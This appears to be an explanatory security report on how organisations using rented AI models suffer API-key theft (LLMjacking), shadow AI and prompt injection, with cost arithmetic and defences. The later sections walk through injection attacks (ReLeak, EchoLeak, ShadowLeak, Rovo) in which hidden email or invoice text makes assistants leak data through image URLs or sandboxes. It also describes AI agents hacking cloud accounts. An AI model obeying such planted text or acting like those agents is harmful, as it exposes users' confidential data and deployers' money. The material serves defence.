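# Model exploitation and unauthorised model use in organisations that deploy third-party AI

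## What an organisation exposes when it uses another company's model

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence rent it from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which trains a large language model (a program that answers text with text and, increasingly, takes actions), runs it on its own or a partner's computers, and charges others to use it. The provider is the company that builds a model or hosts it for others to use. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or products, such as a bank whose staff draft letters with Claude or a shop whose website has a chatbot built on GPT.

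Using another company's model exposes an organisation to model exploitation, in which somebody makes the model, or the access to it, serve a purpose the organisation did not allow. It also exposes the organisation to unauthorised model use, in which people use a model the organisation has not approved, or use an approved one when they or their purpose are not permitted. The two overlap, since a thief who uses a company's account does both. What the organisation can do about either depends on which parts of the system it controls.

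### One request, from the user to the bill

Suppose a home insurer runs a claims assistant on its website, and a customer asks whether their claim for a burst pipe has been paid.

The question goes first to the application, which is the insurer's own software. The application checks the customer's login, fetches the claim record, and combines the question, the record and some standing instructions into one block of text, called the prompt. The insurer controls nearly all of this, including which records the application can fetch and whether the model can only answer questions or can also take actions such as issuing a refund. It does not control what the customer types or what the plumber wrote on the invoice attached to the claim. That is a problem because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no fully dependable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection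 attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the model's input, for example on the plumber's invoice, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's.

The application needs an API key to call the model. The key is a secret string that lets anyone who has it use the model on the owner's account. The provider issues the key and decides what limits the owner can put on it, while the insurer decides where to store it, who can read it and when to replace it. Unless the insurer has set extra restrictions, the provider treats any request with a valid key as the insurer's, whoever sent it. Stealing a key is therefore one way to carry out LLMjacking, in which criminals take over an organisation's paid access to AI models and use or resell it at the organisation's expense. Some deployers plant canaries, which are fake secrets such as dummy keys, in places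 where real keys might leak. Each canary is unique and has no legitimate use, so any use of it shows where the leak occurred.

A careful deployer also puts a gateway between its applications and its providers. This is a service that checks, routes and records every request sent through it, and it can enforce rules from two written documents. The approved model catalogue lists the models the organisation permits, with their versions, hosting routes, permitted uses, data limits and owners. The usage policy sets out who may use which models, with what data and for what purposes. The gateway can refuse a request if the model is outside the catalogue or the team isn't permitted to use the model. The deployer sets these rules even if it bought the gateway software from another company. But the gateway can't check requests that bypass it, such as those an employee makes to a chatbot on a personal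 phone. That is a typical case of shadow AI, meaning AI tools and models used at work without the organisation's approval.

The gateway may send the request to the company that built the model, to a cloud platform that hosts it, or to an aggregator, which resells access to many providers' models through one interface. Different companies, under different contracts, may therefore handle text sent to the same model. The insurer chooses the route, but if it chooses an aggregator, the aggregator may pick the host.

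The provider's computers then run the trained model on the prompt to get an answer, a step called inference. The provider controls almost everything here, including the model's training, its safety filters, the hardware, and when old versions are withdrawn. The insurer chooses a model and adjusts a few settings. It can't fix a weakness in the model, so it has to work around it. The provider can also suspend accounts that break its terms of use, so a customer who gets the claims assistant to write malware may put the insurer's whole service at risk.

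The answer comes back to the application, which displays it or acts on it, again under the insurer's control. Both companies may keep a log. The insurer's log can tie the request to a named customer, while the provider's log will often show little more than the account and the key. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store the prompts and answers they process. This reduces what an intruder or a court could get from the provider, but it doesn't affect the copies in the insurer's own logs. The insurer can't inspect the provider's disks, so it has to rely on contracts and audit reports as evidence that the provider keeps the promise. If neither company stores the prompts, investigators can't later find out from the logs what a thief asked the model to do.

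Finally, the insurer is exposed through its bill. Providers usually charge for inference by the amount of text processed, both input and output. The provider sets the price and measures the usage. The insurer can give each application its own key, without which the bill may not separate charges by application, and it can set whatever budgets and alerts the provider offers. At a hypothetical price of one cent a request, a thief who sends ten requests a second adds $8,640 a day. If the insurer checks its bill only once a month, the theft can add about $260,000 before the insurer notices.

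### Wrong model or wrong use

Whether a model is approved and whether a use is permitted are separate questions, and an organisation can get one right and the other wrong. The table shows an example of each combination at the insurer.

| | Permitted user and purpose | Forbidden user or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved model** | A claims handler summarises a complaint in the company's own assistant. | A thief uses the company's stolen API key to run a chatbot business. |
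| **Unapproved model** | A claims handler, whose job includes summarising complaints, does it in a personal chatbot account. | A departing employee pastes the client list into a personal chatbot account to write sales pitches for a competitor. |

The bottom row is shadow AI. A catalogue addresses that row but not the thief, who is using the model the company approved. A usage policy forbids what the thief does, but the thief has no reason to obey it. The top left cell is mostly safe, but the complaint itself may contain an injected instruction, so a leak can still occur when the model is approved and the user and purpose are permitted. An auditor who checks only the catalogue and the policy would not detect this problem.

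### Who does the harm

Thieves from outside the organisation mostly want computation that somebody else pays for, either to use or to resell. Some also want to hide behind another company's name while doing work the provider would ban. The deployer loses money first, but it can also lose service, because the thief's traffic counts against the account's limits and the provider may close the account when it notices the abuse.

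Customers can misuse the deployed product through its ordinary interface. In the mildest case, someone finds that an insurer's claims assistant will also do homework, and uses it as a free general-purpose model while the insurer pays for the inference. Others seek something more valuable, such as another customer's record or a refund they aren't owed. If they succeed, the insurer loses data or money. It may also face a dispute over whether it must honour what its assistant promised.

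Malicious insiders already have a login. They may want data to sell or take to their next job, or they may run a private business on their employer's account. Any single request can look like ordinary work, which makes insiders harder to detect than a thief abroad using a stolen login.

Well-meaning staff sometimes use unapproved tools to save time. When a handler pastes a medical report into a personal chatbot account because the approved tool is slower or worse, the insurer loses control of the report even though no attacker is involved. It may have no contract covering that account, and it certainly has no log. It may also have broken privacy law or a promise to the customer. A lawsuit creates another legal problem, because prompts and answers can count as business records that a company must preserve. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that a legal hold (an instruction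 to keep evidence) "cannot reach a system nobody knows exists".

### What IBM's breach figures measure

The most widely quoted figures on this come from the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (IBM, 2026), which covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. About one in five organisations had a breach that targeted an AI model or application, and IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of these organisations lacked proper AI access controls. Emerging Europe gives the share with such a breach as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier, and says the controls include role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) and multifactor authentication.

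About 126 of the 602 organisations (21%) had an AI-related breach, and about 116 of those (92%) reported lacking proper access controls. Across the whole sample, IBM found that only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, which is uncertain, roughly half of the organisations without an AI-related breach lacked such controls, compared with nine in ten of those with one. The gap is substantial and in the expected direction, but the data are self-reported, and people who have just had an AI system broken into are probably quicker to call its controls improper.

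According to IBM, compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27% of the AI-related cases, and cloud misconfigurations for another 27%. These weaknesses lie along the path a request takes, largely in parts that the deployer sets up or chooses. IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors, and concluded that how organisations secure a model after deployment matters more than whether they build or buy it. The frequencies support that conclusion, though it also suits IBM, which sells identity and security products. Emerging Europe reported that breaches through connected applications cost $4.37 million on average, below the $4.99 million average for all breaches, while those involving prompt injection averaged $5.89 million. A deployer that fixed only the common faults would still be exposed to prompt injection, one of the most expensive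 causes.

Organisations can also expose their API keys. Only 46% of the organisations studied secured the credentials that machines and agents use in AI workflows, which include API keys, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

Press reports give the same rise in the shadow AI figure, from 20% to 43% in a year, but differ on what it is a percentage of. *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (Callahan, 2026) describes it as a share of all security breaches, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) as a share of security incidents, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) as a share of the sample. IBM's 2026 press release omits the figure. The best guide to what it measures is the chart behind the earlier 20%, in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Breached organisations were asked, "Has your organization experienced a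 security incident involving shadow AI?" Twenty per cent said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure.

The 43% is most likely the share of breached organisations that reported at least one shadow AI incident. This assumes that the question was the same as the previous year's, which it would have to be for the comparison with 20% to make sense. An organisation could truthfully answer yes about an incident unrelated to the breach that brought it into the study, so the figure does not show that shadow AI causes 43% of breaches. IBM itself blurred this distinction in 2025 by writing beside the chart that shadow AI incidents "accounted for 20% of breaches".

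The rise is also hard to interpret because each year's study draws a different set of organisations. Better awareness could explain part of it, but counting every "unsure" answer from 2025 as a "yes" would bring that year's total to only 31%. The reported consequences are still serious. According to Emerging Europe, 49% of shadow AI incidents involved data loss or compromise, 42% disrupted operations, and about one in five resulted in a regulatory fine.

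These percentages don't show how likely an organisation is to suffer a breach, because the study included only organisations that had suffered one. The 602 could have come from a population of 1,000, where breaches would be routine, or of 100,000, where they would be rare, and every percentage in the report could be the same. The 92% is also weak evidence that access controls work, because the study has no unbreached organisations for comparison. The controls may make a large difference if only 30% of unbreached organisations lack them, but may make none if 92% do.

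The 602 organisations also represent breached organisations in general imperfectly. IBM said that the 2025 study's sampling was not scientific, that margins of error do not apply, and that the selection probably favoured organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes. Emerging Europe listed the same limits for the 2026 study. The breaches in the 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), so the sample leaves out the very largest breaches.

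Surveying staff instead of breached organisations gives a better indication of how common incidents are, but has its own problems. Check Point, a security vendor, asked 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals about AI-related security incidents, and 54% reported one, according to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*. Check Point counted unauthorised AI use as an incident, which is a far lower bar than a data breach. Another 24% lacked the visibility to tell whether they had had an incident.

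## How stolen keys and accounts are used, and how to limit the loss

LLMjacking is the unauthorised use of someone else's API key or account to run AI models at their expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the name in 2024 by analogy with cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The thief does not need to find a flaw in the model, or even to break in if the API key is public. The spending continues until somebody cancels the key or a limit stops it.

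In the first attacks that researchers documented, in mid-2024, thieves took cloud credentials (login details for rented computing) from systems they had already broken into, then checked which AI models the accounts could use. At first they used models that the owner had switched on. Later that year, according to CyberInsider, Sysdig found thieves switching on models themselves, so even an organisation that used no AI could receive a large AI bill. On 11 July 2024, Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several companies. Some attacks cost over $100,000 a day when the thieves chose an expensive model such as Claude 3 Opus.

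*The Rise of LLMJacking*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant on 2 November 2026, describes losses of over $100,000 in a day, services that pool stolen access for resale, and one case of more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. That case averaged at least 17 calls a second, compared with about one a second on the day in 2024 that Sysdig described. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that victims may now have very little time to respond.

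### From leak to resale

Developers publish many keys by accident. One common place is a container image, a packaged copy of a program with everything needed to run it, which developers upload to public libraries such as Docker Hub. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an analysis of over 300,000 images found some type of secret in 8.5% of them. The security firm Binarly scanned Docker Hub and confirmed 199 credentials as valid, 81 of which were for AI services (*Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, 2026).

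Websites leak keys too. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working keys to 14 popular services on the public web, 84% of them in JavaScript, the code that a site sends to each visitor's browser. The home insurer would make this mistake if its claims assistant called the model directly from the customer's browser, because the browser would need the key and any customer could read it there. The insurer's server has to make the call instead.

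Other thieves take credentials from staff computers. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes how criminals hide malware in pirated games and similar downloads to collect API keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website. A thief with a copied session token can use the account without entering a password or passing multifactor authentication. Kirk's team at Okta, which sells identity software, examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, posted on the messaging app Telegram in August 2026. They found thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys. An organisation that protects only its API keys therefore leaves exposed most of what this kind of thief collects.

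A trusted tool can also leak a developer's key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, software that runs AI coding agents in isolation. Developers had to approve where an add-on could send credentials, but the software didn't check the destination again on later runs. Anyone who controlled an update to the add-on could redirect the key to their own server, and the security logs would not show that the request included the key. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI and Anthropic, until Docker fixed it on 30 November. Thieves can also steal keys from gateways and evaluation platforms, which hold many of them.

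A thief who finds a key then tests it, usually with a request that costs almost nothing, such as asking the cloud platform whose key it is or sending one short prompt to a cheap model. The owner is unlikely to notice such a small charge, so a test can go undetected unless somebody is monitoring the requests.

A stolen cloud credential may give access to more than the service it was made for. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a guide by Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust, which covers thieves who use the user account behind a Bedrock key to create general-purpose AWS keys. If the owner cancels only the leaked key, the new ones still work. Thieves can also move through an account quickly. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who went from first access to administrator rights in an AWS account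 in November 2025. An administrator can switch on models, raise quotas and delete logs.

Finally, the thief uses the access or sells it. Kirk found sellers offering AI access at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices, and advertising stolen session tokens with software that checks whether the tokens still work. Techzine reported on Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign in which three linked actors divided the work of finding, validating and selling access to AI systems left open to the internet. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The owner of an open system may lose money even if no key leaks, because anyone can send it requests.

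Some of the cheap access on sale comes from free credits rather than from victims like the insurer. Kirk describes a reseller called Poison Claude that collected the $100 credits AWS gives to new accounts and used them to serve nearly 900 active customers. The provider or cloud platform bears that loss, so the size of the resale market is a poor measure of how many deployers have lost keys. Deployers are also exposed when an employee buys discounted access, perhaps from a website that looks legitimate, because the company's prompts then pass through a criminal's server.

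### How quickly thieves use a leaked credential

Decoys give the best measurements of how stolen credentials are used, because researchers know exactly when they planted each fake credential and that nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University ran the largest of these experiments. According to Markovic, they published 300 copies of a standard web-server image on eight public libraries over four months and put decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys in each. Although they didn't advertise the images, thieves used the AWS keys for over 140,000 calls from more than 5,000 internet addresses and spent the entire balances behind the OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

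In the first round, the researchers published 100 images on Docker Hub, and the fastest thief used an AWS key 7.86 seconds after publication. The median was 51 seconds, and thieves had used 93% of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. Docker Hub's download counter lags by five or six minutes, so a developer watching it would usually have seen the first download only after the key had been used. The researchers had also hidden signals in the images that would fire if anyone ran them. None fired in the first round and only three in the second, so the visitors were evidently bots that unpacked the files and searched them for keys.

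The bots didn't always spend at once. Almost all began by asking AWS whose key it was, and about half of the addresses did nothing more. Activity on the OpenAI keys came in short bursts after each upload, followed by several quiet weeks. About a month after the last upload, somebody sent 143 requests through one key in under 24 hours, used over 18 million input tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves had sold the tested keys to buyers who used them later. They call this speculation, but even if it's wrong, a quiet week after a leak doesn't show that nobody has the key.

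In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and no thief tried to run inference with them, apparently because the bots detected the restrictions. A deployer can copy only part of this protection, since a working application needs a key that permits some inference. Thieves might still be able to sell a key restricted to one cheap model.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) measured what happens when a web server exposes its configuration files. hrbrmstr and Glenn Thorpe run a small set of honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do, and filled them with files that appeared to hold real cloud credentials. Each credential was a canary, with a policy that blocked every attempt to do anything costly.

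On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of credentials and began trying them on Bedrock within ten seconds. It made nineteen calls to the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova family, and AWS refused every call. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took a credential and tried it on Bedrock ten seconds later. Over six days, six machines rented from Google's cloud took more than fifty sets of credentials, searching by name for the files where popular AI tools keep their keys. The machines posed as AI companies' web crawlers, apparently because many sites let those crawlers through.

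hrbrmstr offers three explanations for the choice of such a cheap model. The thief may have been checking stock before selling it, may have wanted a large volume of cheap inference, or may have been finding out what else the credential allowed. The refused calls can't settle which. hrbrmstr also can't tell whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing software, so the finding may describe a single operator. Other thieves wanted other things. A separate group that got hold of the decoy credentials tried them on Amazon's email and text-message services.

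Amazon's decoy sensors have recorded AI agents searching for AI keys. On the company's security blog in November 2026, CJ Moses reported on ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents look for and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's worldwide sensor network captured requests from ARTEX agents, including the agents' working memory from campaigns that criminals were running. This evidence is unusually direct, because most decoys show only what an intruder did to the decoy.

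According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals have used ARTEX since at least August 2026 against banks, governments, hospitals, law firms and others, in some cases gaining privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. Its developer said it was meant for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies still circulate. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so its user has to connect one from a provider. An attacker can therefore either sell a stolen AI key or use it to run the next attack without paying for inference. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they are cheap, so cancelling stolen keys would not stop these attackers.

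Amazon's decoys also indicate how fast an agent can widen its access. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that connected to a decoy posing as a server of tools for AI models. Within 348 milliseconds, the agent had read the tool descriptions and picked out the tool that returned cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions over the next 12.7 minutes, including mapping storage and user accounts. A security team that takes 15 minutes to respond would be too late to stop any of these actions.

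All of these decoys were in places that bots already search, and the figures don't measure how often real organisations leave keys there. A key in a private document may go unnoticed for years. But if a key has been on a public library or an open web server, even for a few minutes, the evidence supports assuming that somebody has copied it.

### What a theft costs

If a thief spends at a steady rate *r*, and the owner cancels the stolen access after a time *t*, the loss is *r* × *t*. A hard cap *C*, meaning a limit at which the provider refuses further requests, stops the loss from growing past *C*:

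loss = the smaller of *r* × *t* and *C*

Kirk mentions one organisation that was billed nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. A thief who spent $1 million in eight hours would spend $125,000 an hour, or about $2,083 a minute.

| What stops the thief | Time until spending stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The owner cancels the key after ten minutes | 10 minutes | about $20,800 |
| The owner cancels the key after eight hours | 8 hours | $1,000,000 |
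| The provider enforces a $5,000 cap | 2 minutes 24 seconds | $5,000 |

Cancelling a stolen key within ten minutes of its first misuse would be an excellent response for most organisations, but at this rate the loss after ten minutes is four times the cap. To keep the loss within the cap, a security team would have to cancel the key within two and a half minutes, which few could do, particularly at night.

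A deployer has more time to limit the loss when a thief uses a stolen key slowly. In early 2026 a small software company reported a bill of about $82,000 after somebody stole its key to Gemini, Google's model, and used it for roughly two days. The average was about $28 a minute, and at that rate cancelling the key after ten minutes would have kept the loss below $300. The company needed somebody to notice on the first day, which is much easier to arrange than a response in two minutes. A deployer can lower the maximum rate of loss by asking the provider for a smaller quota of requests or tokens per minute.

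The time *t* starts with the thief's first paid request and ends when the last stolen credential stops working. It includes the delay before the usage appears in any record, the time until someone looks, the time to identify the key, and often an argument about whether cancelling it will break something. If the thief has made more keys, *t* continues until the owner finds and cancels those too.

### Why a billing alert is not a limit

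A billing alert sends a message when spending passes a chosen figure, but the provider continues to answer requests and charge the deployer for them. Some billing pages call this figure a budget, so it is easy to mistake it for a spending limit. A deployer should check whether the provider stops answering requests when spending reaches the figure or only sends an alert.

Alerts are also late, since cloud platforms often calculate charges hours after the usage. Suppose the insurer sets an alert at $5,000, the charges take three hours to appear, and the person on call needs another hour to see the message and cancel the key. The thief in the example passes $5,000 after two minutes and 24 seconds and can keep using the key for four more hours. The total loss is about $505,000, roughly 100 times the alert threshold.

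A prepaid balance can put a hard cap on losses. The Stony Brook researchers deliberately exposed their OpenAI and Claude keys to thieves and could lose only what they had paid in. The 18 million input tokens that emptied one account would have cost $54 at a hypothetical price of $3 per million. Automatic top-up removes this protection, because the provider charges the deployer's card again whenever the balance runs low.

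The deployer also needs to know how quickly the provider enforces a cap. If the provider adds up the charges only every five minutes, the thief in the example could spend about another $10,400 after passing $5,000. A thief could spend $150,000 in a 30-day month under a cap of $5,000 a day, but not under a cap of $5,000 a month. A cap on one key may not apply to other keys in the same account, so an organisation with twenty keys capped at $5,000 each could lose $100,000 if somebody stole them all, unless it also set a cap on the whole account.

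The spending cap for a provider key has to be set at the provider, because a thief with the key can call the provider directly and bypass any budget set in the gateway. A gateway budget does limit the loss when somebody steals a credential for the gateway itself, or when an employee or a faulty program spends too much through it.

When a thief uses up a hard cap, the legitimate application stops too and customers see errors, which is probably why some organisations avoid hard caps. An unusually busy day can have the same effect. If the insurer's assistant normally costs $400 a day and has never cost more than $1,500, a daily cap of $5,000 leaves reasonable room for growth, but somebody must be available to raise it when thousands of customers file claims at once after a storm. If lives depend on a service, the organisation might accept a much higher cap and pay people to watch the spending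 around the clock. An internal writing assistant can have a lower cap, because a few hours without it cost less than almost any theft.

### What the other preventive measures buy

**Narrow permissions.** A key for the claims assistant might permit calls to one model, only from the insurer's own internet addresses, with no power to create keys or change settings. Kirk recommends address restrictions because they make a key stolen from a company's network fail anywhere else. Such restrictions would have stopped a thief like the one in Tokyo, but not an intruder already working from inside the company's systems. Limiting the key to a cheap model reduces how fast a thief can spend. But somebody has to work out what each application needs and keep the permissions up to date. An application may fail when a developer switches to a newer model, and people who work while travelling don't have fixed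 addresses. People are then tempted to grant every permission and narrow them later.

**Short-lived credentials.** Instead of keeping a permanent key in a file, an application can prove its identity to the cloud platform and receive a credential that expires within, say, an hour. This doesn't prevent quick misuse. Thieves tried the temporary credentials from hrbrmstr's decoys within ten seconds, and at the rate in the worked example, a credential with an hour left is worth $125,000 to a thief. Short lifetimes are far more effective against resale. In the Stony Brook study, somebody spent the OpenAI balance about a month after the last upload, when a one-hour credential would already have expired. The measure takes engineering work, some providers don't offer it for every service, and an application stops if it can't renew its credential. It also fails if the thief controls the computer that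 requests the credentials, because the thief can request new ones.

**Giving each application its own key** shortens *t*. When an unfamiliar charge appears against the claims assistant's key, the insurer knows where to look and can cancel that key without stopping its fraud-detection tool or staff chatbot. With a single shared key, the person on call has to choose between letting the theft continue and shutting down everything, and may well wait for a manager. Separate keys give the insurer more to store and replace, and each additional key is another that could leak. That seems a good trade for any organisation that keeps a list of its keys and their owners, but without a list, some keys can be forgotten.

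**Switching off AI services nobody uses.** Thieves now switch on models themselves, so a cloud account is worth stealing even if nobody has ever used AI in it. The organisation can set a rule above the level of individual accounts that blocks model calls except where it has approved them. An intruder who becomes administrator of one account then can't undo the rule. According to tl;dr sec's summary, Garcia's guide includes rules of this kind for Bedrock. The main drawback is delay, since a team that wants to try a model must ask first. For an organisation with many cloud accounts, most of which don't need AI, this is probably the least burdensome of the measures here. It doesn't protect keys bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

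Secret-scanning software searches code and container images for text that looks like a key. It works best when it blocks publication. More than half of the AWS keys in the first round of the Stony Brook study were used within a minute, so a nightly scan of public code would alert the owner too late. False alarms interrupt developers, who may learn to dismiss them. Scanners also check only the places that the organisation knows about. Flare's *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* found more than 10,000 images leaking working credentials in a single month, and traced a significant portion of the leaks to personal or contractors' accounts that no company was monitoring. Flare sells a scanning service, but its finding, if anything, counts against scanners that check only a company's own code.

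Finding a leaked key is useful only if somebody then cancels it. Flare reported that developers often deleted the exposed secret from the image, but 75% didn't cancel or replace the key. Deleting the secret doesn't remove copies that bots have already taken. *Keys on Doormats* reports that about half of the exposed credentials disappeared from websites within two weeks of the researchers warning the owners.

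**Rotation** means replacing keys on a schedule, whether or not anybody suspects a leak. It is a weak defence against a fast thief. With nightly rotation, a key that leaks at a random moment stays valid for twelve hours on average, which at $125,000 an hour comes to $1.5 million. Rotation is useful for disabling leaked keys that nobody noticed, such as a key in an old image or one that a thief is holding to sell. An application that still uses the old key will fail, so manual rotation tends to be risky and rare. Automatic rotation takes more work to set up, but it gives the organisation a practised way to replace a key within minutes when it finds a strange charge on the bill.

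## How a deployed application can be turned against its owner

People without a stolen key can still misuse a model through the product the deployer has built on it, or through a document that the product reads. If they misuse the insurer's claims assistant, the provider receives an ordinary request from the insurer's server with the insurer's key, so address restrictions, short-lived credentials and key rotation do not prevent this.

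An attacker can insert instructions into the model's input (prompt injection), use the product for unrelated work, send enough requests to exhaust the owner's budget or capacity, or collect the model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Prompt injection is usually the most serious of these because it can expose other people's data.

### Why prompt injection persists

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might try to persuade a claims assistant to approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or an invoice, and the user may be an innocent employee. Indirect injection is generally harder to prevent because a deployer can make customers log in and ban those who misbehave, but can't do the same to everyone who writes something the model reads.

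Both kinds work because a model receives "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). Providers add markers to separate the developer's instructions from other text and train their models to give those instructions priority. But the model learns this priority as a tendency, and some texts overcome it. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models.

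Part of the difficulty is that people often want a model to follow instructions in a document. A claims handler who asks an assistant to deal with an email wants it to carry out the sender's request, within reason. A request to send a settlement letter to a new address could come from the customer or from a fraudster, and both might word it identically. The text alone doesn't show who wrote the request or what that person has a right to ask for, so the model can't reliably tell the two apart.

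Attackers are already planting such text. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Prompt injection was also among the main attack patterns recorded by the security company Wiz's decoy AI servers, according to its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. An established business has done something similar. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as an anti-abuse measure, sent visiting AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company says it will stop.

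### How an unread email could leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can search the emails and files that its user has permission to read. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways to steal confidential data through Copilot. The research team at the network security company Cato Networks had found them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each one worked.

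In one attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which used an image, the attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee never opens it, but later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searches the mailbox for relevant material and retrieves the email, which puts the hidden instructions into the same prompt as the employee's question. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did not block them.

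Copilot then follows the instructions. It looks up confidential information the employee is allowed to see and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically loads the image through Microsoft's Bing service, which fetches it from the attacker's server. The request includes the full address, so the server receives the confidential information without the employee clicking on or approving anything.

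The researchers found two other ways to extract data. First, they made Copilot save an office document with confidential data embedded in a link, and the data left the organisation when Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file. Second, they used Copilot's ability to run short programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no network access. They got round the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated that flaw critical, with a score of 8.6 out of 10.

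Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato reported the last of these. Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install but also couldn't have repaired the flaws themselves. Before the fixes, they could only have protected themselves by limiting what Copilot could read or switching it off.

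Cato sells AI security products and gains from findings like this, but Microsoft's fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. The flaws could have let outsiders steal data from a widely used product. Cato knows of no customer who lost data, though some may have.

The same researchers had disclosed an earlier flaw in Copilot, EchoLeak, in June 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account of the attack, which also began with an email and ended with an image address. A later analysis, *EchoLeak* (2025), lists the defences that Copilot had at the time: a filter for injected instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and browser rules against loading content from unapproved websites. The attack worked despite all of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Copilot has since gained abilities, and Faisal points out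 that each new one created another way for data to leak. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that Cato used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Copilot and refine the attacks, which criminals can presumably do too.

Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found by including it in a web address that it then visited. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the provider's systems, the employer's own browser and network records might not include it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak of work tickets and internal documents from Rovo, an assistant made by the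 software company Atlassian. The leak bypassed a setting that organisations use to control Rovo's web searches. An administrator who blocks one route for leaking data may therefore leave others open.

### One invoice, three designs

The software developer Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text written by an attacker, and a way to send data out. A system with all three can leak private data to the attacker, and removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

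Suppose the plumber's invoice contains hidden instructions to collect customers' bank details and send them to an outside address, and the model obeys. If the assistant receives only the invoice and the handler's question, and can only answer the handler, it has no bank details to collect. It could still give the handler a false summary, perhaps overstating the price the insurer agreed to, and the insurer might overpay one claim.

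If the assistant can also read all of the handler's mail, it can find the bank details, but its answer goes to the handler, who already has access to them. The details leak only if something can carry them outside, such as an image that the browser loads or a draft reply that the handler sends without reading closely. A deployer may not know that such a route exists, just as Microsoft's customers didn't know.

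If the assistant can also send mail, it can send the details to the attacker within seconds. It can write to the handler's colleagues from an address they trust and pass the hidden instructions on to their assistants.

| What the assistant can do | What the invoice can cause | Customers exposed by one success |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the invoice alone | A false summary | 1 |
| Read all of the handler's mail | A leak, if the answer has a way out | up to 3,000 |
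| Read all mail and send messages | A direct leak, and messages to colleagues | 3,000 or more |

The table assumes that a handler's mailbox contains bank details for 3,000 customers. If an attacker sends 200 such invoices to different handlers and a filter stops 95% of them, ten get through. With the most powerful design, those ten expose up to 30,000 customers. A filter that missed half as many would reduce that to 15,000. If the insurer kept the original filter but let the assistant read only the correspondence on the claim being handled, the ten invoices would expose ten customers.

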